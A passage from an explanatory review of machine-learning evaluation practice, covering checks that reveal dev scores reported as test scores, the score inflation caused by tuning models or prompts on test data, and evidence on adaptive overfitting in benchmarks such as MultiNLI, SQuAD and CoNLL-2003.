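One RTE "test" score that fits 277 examples is weak evidence of mislabelling, but a whole column of such scores is much stronger evidence. If ten scores really came from the 3,000 test examples, the chance that all ten would fit 277 examples would be 0.277^10, or about 1 in 376,000. This treats the last digits of the scores as unrelated, which is reasonable when the systems give different numbers of correct answers. When all ten scores do fit, the chance that they are genuine test scores is harder to state, because it also depends on how common mislabelling is.

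Scores with two decimal places can show for certain that a "test" score did not come from the full test set. On 277 examples, 210 correct answers give 75.81 per cent, but on 3,000 examples the nearest possible scores are 75.80 and 75.83. A single run therefore can't have scored 75.81 on a full test set of 3,000 examples.

The check requires the number of examples actually scored. Counting the rows in the released files is safer than relying on rounded sizes in a paper, but some datasets contain examples that standard scoring leaves out, such as the MultiNLI pairs without a majority label. The check can't rule out any one-decimal percentage reported as the mean of five runs on 277 examples, because that mean can take as many values as a single run on 1,385 examples. It still works for the median of five runs, which is the score of a real run. The check doesn't work in this simple form for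 F1, whose denominator changes with the system's answers.

The idea comes from psychology, where Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, used it to check average answers on questionnaires with whole-number responses. In their invented example, 28 people rate a statement from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. That mean is impossible, because a total of 145 points gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21.

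They tried the test on 260 articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 had suitable data, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean. They obtained the data for nine articles on request, and all nine had at least one reporting error. An impossible number is thus good evidence of a mistake, but the test doesn't show what the correct number is or how the mistake happened.

A mean reported to D decimal places can be checked against the sample size if the sample is smaller than 10^D. A percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three, so the limit is 1,000 examples, and MultiNLI is far above it. With two decimal places the limit is 10,000. MultiNLI's matched dev set, with 9,815 examples, is just below that, but the check has almost no power there because about 98 per cent of all percentages with two decimal places are possible on that set. Ten scores from some other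 large set would all fit it about 83 per cent of the time. Comparing the dev and test columns is much more informative on MultiNLI, while checking the count of correct answers works better on RTE.

Several measures of the same answers narrow the possibilities further. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), by Fazekas and Kovács, describes how to check whether any set of right and wrong answers could give all the reported scores at once. The free software *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) runs this check after the user enters the scores, their precision, and a description of the test set.

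In one of their examples, a test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples. A system that finds 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives has an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity (share of positives found) of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. No possible set of answers gives all three scores if the accuracy is changed to 0.8474, or if the user enters 110 positives instead of 100. This helps tell whether scores come from the dev or the test set, because the two usually differ in size and in the number of examples of each class.

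Kovács and Fazekas report that the method uncovered a systematic flaw in more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. The flaw concerned the circular area that the camera captures, and it biased the ranking of methods in almost all of the papers. The software can also detect, from the scores alone, a mistake that had inflated results in eleven papers on predicting premature birth. An earlier study co-written by Kovács had found that mistake by rebuilding all eleven systems.

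Whether the software classifies a result as impossible depends on the set-up the user entered. If the authors averaged over seeds or left out some examples without saying so, the software may report a contradiction even when the scores are correct.

### Documented cases

Corrections of development scores misreported as test scores are hard to find. The mistake may be rare, or few people may look for it and few authors may publish a correction when they find it. The closest documented cases involve unclear splits and evaluation methods.

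*Erratum (EMNLP 2021 Paper)* (Tao, 2022) lists corrections to *Aligning Actions Across Recipe Graphs*, a paper about matching the steps of different recipes for the same dish, in which two researchers at Samsung had noticed inconsistent reporting. The paper scored its own systems on a single split of 238 training, 29 dev and 30 test recipes but compared them with earlier results from tenfold cross-validation, and it mentioned this difference only in the appendix. The team had also accidentally split the data again and lost the original split, so they could no longer reproduce the exact results. They scored the saved models on the new split and found the results broadly comparable. However, a new random split can put old training recipes into the new test set, so such a comparison is weak evidence.

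Another case is software that detects distorted patterns of thinking, such as overgeneralising, in text. *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* (2025) compares its results with those of Babacan and colleagues (2025), whose paper mentions both validation and test sets. That paper doesn't specify whether the validation examples came from the training data or whether the 20 per cent test set served both purposes. The later study could not determine which, so it kept 20 per cent of the data apart as a test set and tuned only on the rest. There is also a mismatch in the scores. One table gives an overall F1 of 0.45, but the F1 scores for the separate categories in another table average 0.32. The averaging method could explain the difference, since an average that gives more weight to common categories is often higher.

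The third case shows how little the tables may reveal. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (*Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, 2020) reviewed systems that find names in a text and the relations between them, such as who lives where. They found that Sanh and colleagues (2019) described a strict scoring rule but used a looser one, and removed all sentences without any relation from both the training and the test data. Both changes make the task easier. Taillé and colleagues write that the mistakes are "almost invisible in their paper" and could be detected only in the code. One clue was a score for a set-up that is impossible under the standard rules.

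Readers can check the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP papers, to see whether a paper has been corrected. According to its instructions, *Requesting Corrections*, revised papers carry a watermark on the front page. Copies downloaded before the revision won't have it.

### Finding such flaws with language models

Language models could do much of the work of comparing tables and counting correct answers, which is tedious for people and easy for software. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models the same instructions and the same published paper, which reported about 99 per cent accuracy at recognising gestures in drone videos. The data came from only six people, with 90 per cent of the samples used for training and 10 per cent for testing, so the same people almost certainly appeared in both. All six models found this problem.

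The result is encouraging but narrow. Varga used a single paper that he already believed to be flawed, so the experiment can't show how often the models would report a flaw in a sound one. The instructions also told the models to look at the evaluation and asked whether the results were free of data leakage. The flaw was overlap between training and test data, which a careful reader could infer from the description of the dataset. Selection on the test set often leaves no such evidence in the paper.

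*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looks for errors of every kind in published AI papers, with human reviewers judging what it reports. In one 2018 paper, the checker found a dataset's size given as 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. This is close to what the granularity check needs, since a model that has the real size of a test set can compare it with the reported scores.

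*FLAWS* (2025) is a benchmark that measures whether models can locate errors in papers. A model gets credit if the passage it points to contains, or is part of, the passage known to be wrong. This works well for a false statement in one place, but a dev score printed as a test score is harder to handle this way, because each table can look correct and the problem appears only when someone compares them.

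### Selection that leaves no matching numbers

Under protocol C, where a team reports the best of its test scores, the dev and test scores are both real measurements on different examples, so on MultiNLI they will usually differ by a few tenths of a point, just as they would if the team had done everything correctly. Different numbers show that the team probably used two sets, but they don't show which set it used to choose the system.

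Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, found this kind of hidden selection outside NLP, in programs that look for unusual graphs, such as molecules with an odd structure. They examined the code of the UB-GOLD benchmark and 14 other projects, and eight of the 14 used test labels to choose a checkpoint or hyperparameters. UB-GOLD's paper states that its developers tuned hyperparameters on the test data, and it calls the results upper bounds. It doesn't mention that the code also kept the checkpoint with the best test score from each run. Lu and Yan could find this only by reading the code. The AutoML program that Zhang and Zhao examined had a similar flaw, which no results table had shown.

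Sometimes the only evidence is a paper's own account. *Zuse* (2026) presents a language model for European languages. Its developers chose models using a European test suite and the dev split of an English one, but they also scored five large checkpoints on the English test splits. The accuracies ranged from 0.859 to 0.866. If the lowest and highest scores both come from the split with 764 examples, they correspond to 656 and 662 correct answers. The developers put the margin of error for one such score at about 2.5 points, so differences this small could easily be luck. They recorded these test scores while deciding on their main model and state that they can't claim the scores were independent of the choice.

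## How much does a paper gain by tuning on the data it reports?

Matching numbers can show which set a score came from, but not how much selection raised it. Measuring the increase requires every configuration's score on both sets, including those researchers normally throw away. Fregonara and colleagues collected such scores by training 36,000 models. Choosing the configuration on the test set instead of the dev set raised the reported score by 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the task and model.

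### One set of models, chosen in two ways

The experiment covered three GLUE tasks: RTE, MRPC (paraphrase detection), and CoLA (judging whether an English sentence is grammatical). It also covered two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST-1D (a simplified digit-recognition task). The researchers fine-tuned the same eight pretrained models, including BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, on each language task.

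GLUE's test labels are hidden, so they pooled each task's public training and dev examples and made new splits. RTE's pool has 2,767 examples. For each run, they drew 2,767 training examples from it with replacement, which leaves out about 37 per cent of the pool, and split the leftover examples evenly into dev and test sets of about 509 each. They then trained 30 randomly chosen configurations, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs, the random seed and two other settings. They scored each configuration on both sets and calculated the test-tuning gain. They did this 30 times for each model, with a new split each time.

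The dev choice and the test choice come from the same 30 trained models, so they differ only in the set used to choose. The dev and test sets are also the same size and come from the same pool, so the average gain also estimates how much choosing a model on a set inflates its score on that set.

| Task | Test examples per run | Gain for the eight models, points | Average gain, points | Average gain, examples | Run-to-run standard deviation, points |
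|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 | 9 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.3 | 10 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.1 | 8 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 13 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The average gain in points is fifteen times as large on RTE as on CIFAR-10, but the average gain on each dataset is close to ten test examples. A few lucky answers raise the score a lot on a small test set and hardly at all on a large one.

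The gains are between half and one standard error of a single score. Thirty equally good configurations with independent random errors would gain about two standard errors, so the real gains are a quarter to a half of that estimate. This is consistent with the two corrections to the formula, since the configurations share test examples and differ in quality.

Fregonara and colleagues did not test MultiNLI or the other large GLUE tasks. If the same proportions held on the matched MultiNLI dev set, where the standard error is about 0.36 points, tuning 30 configurations on it would add 0.2 to 0.35 points, or 20 to 35 more sentence pairs labeled correctly. On RTE's official dev set, which has 277 examples instead of 509, the gain would probably be closer to 2.4 points than 1.8.

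The gain was exactly zero in 48 per cent of the CIFAR-10 runs and 13 per cent of the MRPC runs, nearly always because the same configuration scored best on both sets. Lucky seeds only partly explained the gains in the other runs. The seed accounted for 16 to 28 per cent of the variation in the gain, and the learning rate for 24 to 32 per cent.

The researchers describe the inflation as small compared with other sources of noise. For 35 of the 40 pairings of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's test score across its 30 runs. RoBERTa-base, for example, gained 1.3 points on RTE, where its standard deviation was 1.9. The exceptions were four of the models on MRPC and the small model DistilBERT on RTE.

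This is right about size, but noise and bias distort scores differently. Run-to-run variation raises a score as often as it lowers it, and averaging more runs removes it. Tuning on the test set only raises the score, so averaging leaves the error in place. Much of the run-to-run variation also comes from drawing new test examples each time. When two systems are compared on the same fixed test set, much of that variation cancels out, but the gain from tuning only one of them on the test set remains.

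The gain also disappeared on new data. Fregonara and colleagues took the models they had selected on CIFAR-10 and scored them on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers had collected to match the original. The models chosen on the dev set averaged 86.16 per cent and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12, so tuning on the test set had raised the reported score without producing a better model.

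### Whether rankings survive

Readers often care more about which system is best than about its score. Fregonara and colleagues therefore ranked the eight models on each benchmark by their average test score when tuned on the dev set, and then changed the tuning in two ways.

One comparison used the test-tuned score for a single model and the dev-tuned scores for its seven rivals. Repeating this for every model on all five benchmarks gave 40 cases, and the model rose in the ranking in 18 of them. On RTE, for example, BERT-base rose from fifth to third when its score went from 67.9 to 69.6. The other comparison used test-tuned scores for all eight models, and a model overtook a rival in only two of the 40 cases. One was on MRPC, where the model had trailed by 0.3 points, and the other was on CoLA, where it had trailed by 0.14 points. The best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

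Test-tuning lifted every model by a similar amount. The researchers conclude that comparing test-tuned results with one another is reasonable if authors disclose the tuning. They don't recommend test-tuning, and they call it unfair to compare test-tuned systems with dev-tuned ones.

That conclusion needs some qualification for leaderboards in general, because the count of two comes from scores averaged over 30 runs, whereas a paper usually reports results on one split. In a single run, tuning everything on the test set instead of the dev set reversed the order of, on average, 2.5 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models on RTE (about one in eleven) and 3.6 on MRPC (about one in eight). Two runs tuned on the dev set, but using different splits, disagreed on even more pairs, 5.2 for RTE and 7.2 for MRPC, so the order of models with similar scores was unreliable even without tuning on the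 test set.

The models' scores in the experiment were also far apart. On RTE they ranged from 59 to 74 per cent, with an average of two points between neighbours, and a shift of about a point rarely closes a gap that size. The researchers say the same of CIFAR-10, where the models were too widely spaced for tuning to matter. Competing entries on a mature benchmark are much closer. RoBERTa and its predecessor on GLUE, for example, were 0.1 points apart. Scores are also close when a paper compares a model with a slightly modified version of itself.

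Random search is also a mild form of tuning, because it draws all 30 configurations without looking at any results. Researchers who tune by hand, and programs that learn from earlier trials, concentrate on whatever has scored well so far, so they may fit the test set more closely. Fregonara and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. They chose random search because the published cases of test-tuning they know of used independent trials.

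Equal tuning effort is the condition that matters most in practice. All eight models got 30 configurations from the same ranges, but researchers have an obvious reason to tune their own new method harder than the baselines. If they tune it on the test set and copy the baselines' scores from earlier papers, the result is close to the unfair comparison in which 18 of 40 models moved up.

### When one system gets more tuning than another

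Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two systems with the same true accuracy, 59.6 per cent, and let each report the best score among its candidates on a test set of 500 questions. The first system always had three candidates. When the second also had three, it won 48 per cent of the 2,000 trials, close to the half expected of equal systems. It won 76 per cent with ten candidates and 94 per cent with fifty. The second system's reported score was on average 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with fifty.

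Those percentages are probably too high for fine-tuned models. The inflation in the simulation was 3.7 points for 20 candidates on 500 questions, about twice what Fregonara and colleagues measured for 30 real configurations on 509 RTE examples. The simulated candidates were all equally good, and real ones differ. But whatever the size of the inflation, if both teams report their best test score, the team that searched more has an advantage even when its system is no better.

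Papers rarely report how many configurations were tried. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who build prediction models often try several ways of preparing the data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realising that this is tuning. They then neither report these trials nor account for them when estimating accuracy. Researchers who list 30 configurations in a paper may therefore have tried many more.

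When Zhang and Zhao audited their program, Orcetra, they found how much unequal effort can distort a comparison. They had compared it with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets, giving each program 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra scored best on 57.1 per cent of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6 per cent and FLAML on 10.9 per cent. A standard significance test on the wins and losses against FLAML gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵.

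Two faults in the set-up produced most of this lead. Orcetra chose its model by test score, while FLAML and AutoGluon chose theirs using only training data. Orcetra also checked the time limit only between models, so a model that it started in the last second ran to completion. Its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. This time Orcetra made its choices on a validation set, an outside process enforced the deadline, and each program got the same share of the computer. Orcetra's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4 per cent to 34.3, against 28.0 for FLAML and 27.3 for AutoGluon. Its remaining lead over each rival could be due to chance.

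To separate the two faults, Zhang and Zhao used the validation and test scores from the new runs to work out how often Orcetra would have won by choosing on each set in the same search. Across the 104 datasets they compared, it would have won 39 (37.5 per cent) by choosing on the test set and 34 (32.7 per cent) by choosing on the validation set, a difference of 4.8 points. They attribute most of the rest of the 25-point fall to unequal computing time. This division is approximate, because the 4.8-point difference and the 25-point fall come from different numbers of datasets.

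In their measurements, the gain averaged 0.27 points, but it was zero on two thirds of the classification datasets and 3.25 points on one. Orcetra's median winning margin in the original comparison was 0.77 points, so a gain concentrated on a minority of datasets could decide some of its wins despite the small average.

Computing time also affected an earlier rerun, which Zhang and Zhao made to test a new feature on the 131 regression datasets. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its own scores were identical on 117 of the datasets and the new feature was never part of the winning model. The computer was busier during the rerun, so FLAML and AutoGluon, which kept to their time limits, tried fewer models, while Orcetra ran for longer.

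### When tuning picks a worse configuration

An inflated score does little harm to users if the chosen system is still the best available. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines how often the chosen system is not the best. It reanalyses seven large collections of published tuning runs, mostly on tabular data, that include both validation and test results for every configuration.

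During a search, the configuration with the best validation score so far changes. Overtuning occurs when the last of these configurations does worse on the test data than an earlier one. Schneider and colleagues express the loss as a share of the improvement that the search could have delivered. If the first configuration has a test error of 20 per cent, a later one 15 and the last one 16, the search has lost one point of a possible five, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the last configuration is worse than the first.

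About 60 per cent of the searches showed no overtuning. Another 10 per cent lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement, and 20 per cent lost between a tenth and all of it. In the remaining 10 per cent, the search ended with a configuration worse than the one it started from.

These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5 per cent of searches in which test performance never improved by as much as 0.001 (a tenth of a point of accuracy). The exclusion makes sense because the ratio is unstable when the denominator is close to zero, but it removes the searches in which tuning could gain little and still do harm. About 6 per cent of all searches are known to have ended worse than they began, and the true share could be higher. Some of the apparent losses will be bad luck on the test set, because the test scores are estimates from a limited number of examples.

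Overtuning also varied widely between collections. One showed almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches, and more than 15 per cent of searches ended below their starting point. In one of these two, which was designed to compare conditions, tuning with 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Replacing a single validation set with repeated cross-validation cut the odds by nearly 40 per cent. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. A fine-tuning experiment on RTE, with about 2,500 training examples and 277 for choosing configurations, is near the small end of the range from 500 to 5,000.

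### Earlier evidence from NLP

The older measurements in NLP show that results can mislead even when a team follows protocol A, choosing a configuration on the dev set and scoring it once on the test set.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained one kind of neural network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed. The tasks involved labeling words, for example as names or events. The researchers then treated the models as if half came from one method and half from another. They repeatedly took 50 models from each half, picked the one with the best dev score from each 50, and tested whether the two picked models differed significantly on the test set.

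A sound procedure should find a significant difference between two identical methods in at most 5 per cent of cases. When Reimers and Gurevych compared the best of 50 runs from each method, they found a significant difference in 9 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Comparing single runs gave 11 to 34 per cent, so selecting the best run helped only a little. On one event-detection task, two selected runs of the same method differed by as much as 8 points of F1.

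The significance test correctly shows that one trained model is better than the other, but it doesn't show that the method behind that model is better. The dev set also gave little guidance about which seed to keep. The rank correlation between dev and test scores was between 0.15 and 0.42 on six of the tasks and about zero on the seventh. For names in English news, 95 per cent of the paired winners were within 0.27 points of each other on the dev set, but within 0.67 points on the test set. The highest dev score is least informative when the true differences are small, as they are when only the seed varies.

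In *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019) asked whether a dev set would exist at all for a language with little labelled data. Papers on such languages often trained on a few hundred examples but used a dev set at least as large to decide when to stop training. Someone who really had so few examples would train on most of them. They repeated earlier experiments and kept two versions of each model, one from the epoch with the best dev score and one from an epoch fixed in advance using results on other languages.

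For inflecting words, such as turning a verb into its past tense, accuracy averaged 51.3 per cent over 103 languages when the dev set was used to choose when to stop training, and 50.0 per cent when training ran to a preset epoch. Using the dev set gave better results for 72 languages and worse results for 23. For Azeri, accuracy was 64 per cent at epoch 217, chosen with the dev set, but had dropped to 46 per cent by the preset epoch, 324. For modernising old spelling, using the dev set helped by 0.7 points on average. For converting names between scripts, the preset epoch did better by half a point.

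The scores obtained with a dev set are measured on test data, so selection does not inflate them. They still overstate what a user with less labelled data could expect, and comparing dev and test scores would not show this. *Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models* (2020), a later study of African languages, shrank the dev set in proportion to the training set, down to ten sentences each. This had only a small effect on performance, so a dev set of realistic size may be enough.

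### Prompts chosen on the benchmark

Many NLP systems now consist of a large language model and a written prompt, with no fine-tuning. Trying another prompt takes little effort, and optimisation programs can use a second language model to write dozens of candidates and keep the best. Choosing the prompt by its score on the benchmark's own questions inflates the reported result, just as tuning other settings on them does.

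Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured this gain on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. They used two tuning methods and eleven open models, and compared several ways of reporting the result from the same shortlist of prompts. Reporting the best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Part of that difference is the real benefit of picking the best prompt, because the reference assumes that a user picks a prompt at random with a slight preference for better ones.

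Another of their reporting methods gives a cleaner estimate. It repeatedly picks the best prompt on half of the questions and scores it on the other half. The resulting score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winning prompt's own score in all four combinations of subject and tuning method. This gap slightly overstates the inflation, because picking the best prompt on half the questions is less reliable than picking it on all of them. Several of these models scored only 15 to 35 per cent on the benchmark, so 0.8 points is still a noticeable share of what tuning appeared to achieve.

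Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested 33 prompts on MultiNLI with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model only had to decide whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. They compared each prompt with the starting prompt on about 5,000 pairs from all ten genres and reported the score on the worst genre, a common measure of whether a system works for everyone. The starting prompt scored lowest on *Verbatim*, the linguistics periodical, at 83.8 per cent. The best of the 33 prompts raised the worst-genre score by 3.8 points.

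To find out how much of that gain chance could explain, they drew 4,000 random resamples of the test examples. In each one, they measured every prompt's lead over the starting prompt and subtracted its lead on the original test set, which simulates the results if no prompt were really better. The best of the 33 still appeared to gain 1.4 points on average, and more than 3.0 points in only 5% of resamples. The 3.8-point improvement on MultiNLI is therefore very unlikely to be luck alone.

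The same method gave the opposite result for CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model sorts into toxic and harmless. The researchers grouped the comments by the identity they mentioned, such as a religion or race, and used the worst score among the eight groups. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, but chance alone would have given 2.7. A team that reported only the best prompt would have claimed a gain of nearly two points for the lowest-scoring group, although the data contain no evidence of a real improvement.

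Part of the problem is that each group holds only a fraction of the test examples. Across the three benchmarks, the gain from chance was about three times larger for the worst group than for accuracy on the whole test set. For MultiNLI, this implies that choosing the best of 33 prompts on all 5,000 pairs would gain 0.4 to 0.5 points by chance, similar to the gains from fine-tuning on mid-sized sets.

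Even the improvements that passed the test on MultiNLI depended on the model. Two prompts gained significantly on *Verbatim* with Gemma. When Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on other models, both did significantly worse than the starting prompt on GPT-4o-mini, while on Qwen3-235B one did significantly worse and the other made no difference. Ordinary selection optimism would shrink a gain towards zero on new data, but it wouldn't turn it into a significant loss. The researchers conclude that the optimisers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes.

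A published score may come from an unusually good prompt even if nobody describes a search. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compares published scores for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning, with the same models' scores under many other prompts. Qwen3's published score on a search benchmark was well above its most common result, while the BGE models' published scores on three tasks were near the bottom of their range. Selecting a prompt on the benchmark would produce a score high in the range, but so would a lucky default prompt.

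## What has years of reuse done to scores on MultiNLI and other language benchmarks?

The gains measured so far come from one team searching on one test set. Scores on a shared benchmark can also become inflated more slowly, as researchers build on the systems that scored well, evaluate the new versions on the same test set and publish the ones that improve. Even if every team follows protocol A, the field ends up comparing hundreds of systems on the same examples. Adaptive overfitting occurs if later systems come to suit those particular examples, so that their scores overstate their accuracy on new data.

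The most direct way to check whether reuse has inflated scores is to collect new examples by the original procedure and run the old systems on them. Researchers have done this for two heavily used language benchmarks and found little or no adaptive overfitting. Nobody appears to have done it for MultiNLI, so the evidence there is less direct.

### How a fresh test set works

The method comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks on which researchers had competed for years. Roelofs writes in *Measuring Generalization and Overfitting in Machine Learning* that every model lost accuracy on the new images, but that there was no evidence of overfitting.

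Those two findings fit together because a score can drop for several reasons. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the old score minus the system's true accuracy on data of the old kind. It is selection optimism produced by the choices of a whole field. The distribution gap is the true accuracy a system loses because the new examples differ in kind from the old ones. Sampling error is luck in drawing the new examples. Suppose a system scores 90 on the old test set and 86.3 on the new one, and its true accuracy is 89 on the old kind of data and 86 on the new kind. The 3.7-point drop combines an adaptivity gap of 1 point, a distribution gap of 3 points and a sampling error of −0.3 points,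 but a researcher sees only the total.

Researchers score many systems on both sets and plot each system's new score against its old one. If the new set is three points harder for every system, those that scored 80 and 90 will score 77 and 87, and the plotted scores will lie on a line below the diagonal with a slope of one. Adaptive overfitting should affect the newest and highest-scoring systems most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. If two points of the better system's lead also came from fitting the old examples, the new scores will be 77 and 85, and the slope will fall to 0.8.

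This reading is valid only if the new set is equally harder for every system, which is often false. If the new examples double every system's error rate, scores of 80 and 90 become 60 and 80, and the slope is 2. If two of the better system's 90 points came from overfitting, its true accuracy on the old kind of data is 88, so it scores 76 on the new set and the slope is still 1.6. Adaptive overfitting can therefore be present even when the slope is above one. A slope below one can also occur without overfitting, for example when errors in the new answer key limit the best systems' scores. If all the systems have overfitted by the same amount, the plot looks the same as it would if the new set were harder.

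It's also hard to collect new examples that match the old ones. Recht and colleagues matched the difficulty of their ImageNet photographs by asking crowdworkers whether each image showed the object in its label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that a few workers' votes are a noisy measure of difficulty. Some images qualified because of lucky votes and were harder than they seemed, just as the configuration with the best dev score tends to be worse than it seems. After correcting for this, they estimated that it explained all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point ImageNet drop.

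### Reading comprehension

In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and must pick out the words that answer a question. The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Between 2016 and 2020, the best F1 rose to more than 40 points above the original baseline. The submission server kept each team's program, so Miller and colleagues could rerun more than 100 systems exactly as submitted.

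For the new test set, they sampled 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's developers had used, leaving out any already in its training or dev set. They took the text as it stood around June 2016 and hired crowdworkers under nearly the same conditions to write 7,938 questions and answers. They then repeated the procedure with articles from the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. To find out how hard the questions were for people, the researchers answered about 1,000 from each set themselves.

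| New test set | Average drop for systems, F1 points | Slope | Drop for human readers, F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 3.0 |

Miller and colleagues read the Wikipedia plot as strong evidence against adaptive overfitting, although its slope, 0.92, is slightly below one. On the original test set, an early system, AllenNLP's BiDAF, scored 77.2, and the leader, XLNet, scored 95.1. At that slope, XLNet's lead of 17.9 points shrinks to 16.5 on new questions, so adaptive overfitting could account for at most about 1.4 points of it.

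Even this is probably an overestimate. XLNet lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions, but so did the human readers, who hadn't tuned on the old ones. The new questions may be a little harder, or their answer key a little harder to match, which would lower the top scores. Higher-ranked systems also didn't consistently lose more. BERT-Large, in eighth place, lost 1.9 points, while Jenga, in 62nd, lost 2.7.

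The answers in the SQuAD dev set are public, and researchers use it heavily to choose models. If that selection had much effect, dev scores should be higher than scores on the hidden test set. The two sets of scores matched closely, with a slope of 0.97, except for three systems whose developers had trained them on the dev set. Comparing the scores can therefore reveal a violation as serious as training on the dev set, but it might not reveal a gain of a few tenths of a point from model selection.

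Miller and colleagues used the same procedure for all four new sets, so the much larger losses on Reddit and Amazon come from the text itself. A researcher who had collected only the Amazon set would have seen a 17-point drop and could easily have blamed it on years of test reuse. Judging from a single system can also mislead. One version of XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times* set, far more than systems with similar SQuAD scores, including other versions of XLNet. Miller (2022) found in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that, across more than 60 shifts in images and text, old and new scores usually lie close to a straight line and systems often keep their relative ranking.

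### Names in the news

CoNLL-2003, on which BERT-large scored much lower on test than on dev, is a task of finding names in news text. Its test set consists of Reuters articles from December 1996, and researchers have compared systems on it since 2003. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, built a matching set, CoNLL++, from Reuters articles published between 5 and 7 December 2020. They labelled it by hand and mixed in articles from the old test set to check that they were following the original labelling style. Their labels for the old articles agreed with the official ones at an F1 of 95.5.

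Liu and Ritter trained more than 20 models on the original training set, chose the settings on the original dev set and averaged the test scores over five seeds. Each point of F1 gained on the old test set corresponded to 2.73 points on the new set of 2020 articles. A recurrent network designed in 2016 scored 20 per cent lower on the new set than on the old one, whereas RoBERTa-large scored 0.6 per cent higher. They concluded that nearly all the progress on the old test set was real, and that it was larger than the old scores suggested.

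A slope of 2.73 doesn't look like adaptive overfitting, but it also shows that the new articles are much harder for the older models than for the newer ones. As in the example of doubled error rates, such a shift could hide a modest amount of overfitting, so Liu and Ritter ran two further experiments.

In one experiment, Liu and Ritter pooled the original articles and randomly redivided them into training, dev and test sets. If twenty years of design choices had favoured the old test articles, the models should have done worse on the new test set. All but two did better, by up to 3 per cent. However, the original training articles date from August 1996, months before the test articles, and a random division mixes the two periods. That probably makes the task easier and could mask a small loss from overfitting. Liu and Ritter had the resources for only one new division, and they acknowledge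 that it may have been an easy one.

The other experiment is more convincing. ELMo, a language model from 2018, learned from news published between about 2007 and 2011. Liu and Ritter retrained it on news from 2016 to 2019. Its score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on the 1996 articles barely changed, from 92.4 to 92.1. Both versions of ELMo share a design and a history of test-set reuse, so adaptive overfitting can't explain the 3.7-point gain. Retraining Flair, a similar model, on newer text raised its 2020 score by 1.2 points but lowered its 1996 score by 1.6. Liu and Ritter also gave RoBERTa-base extra training on news from a single year, and found that later years tended to help it more on the 2020 articles (a correlation of 0.55). They blame most of the losses on temporal drift, meaning that the models learned their general knowledge of language from text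 much older than the test articles.

### Rankings on a standard split

The ranking of systems can change on new data even when their scores hold up. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Researchers on this task use a standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles, a fixed division into training, dev and test sets. Gorman and Bedrick retrained six taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported as the best at the time. On the standard test set of about 130,000 words and punctuation marks, every tagger was significantly better than its predecessor.

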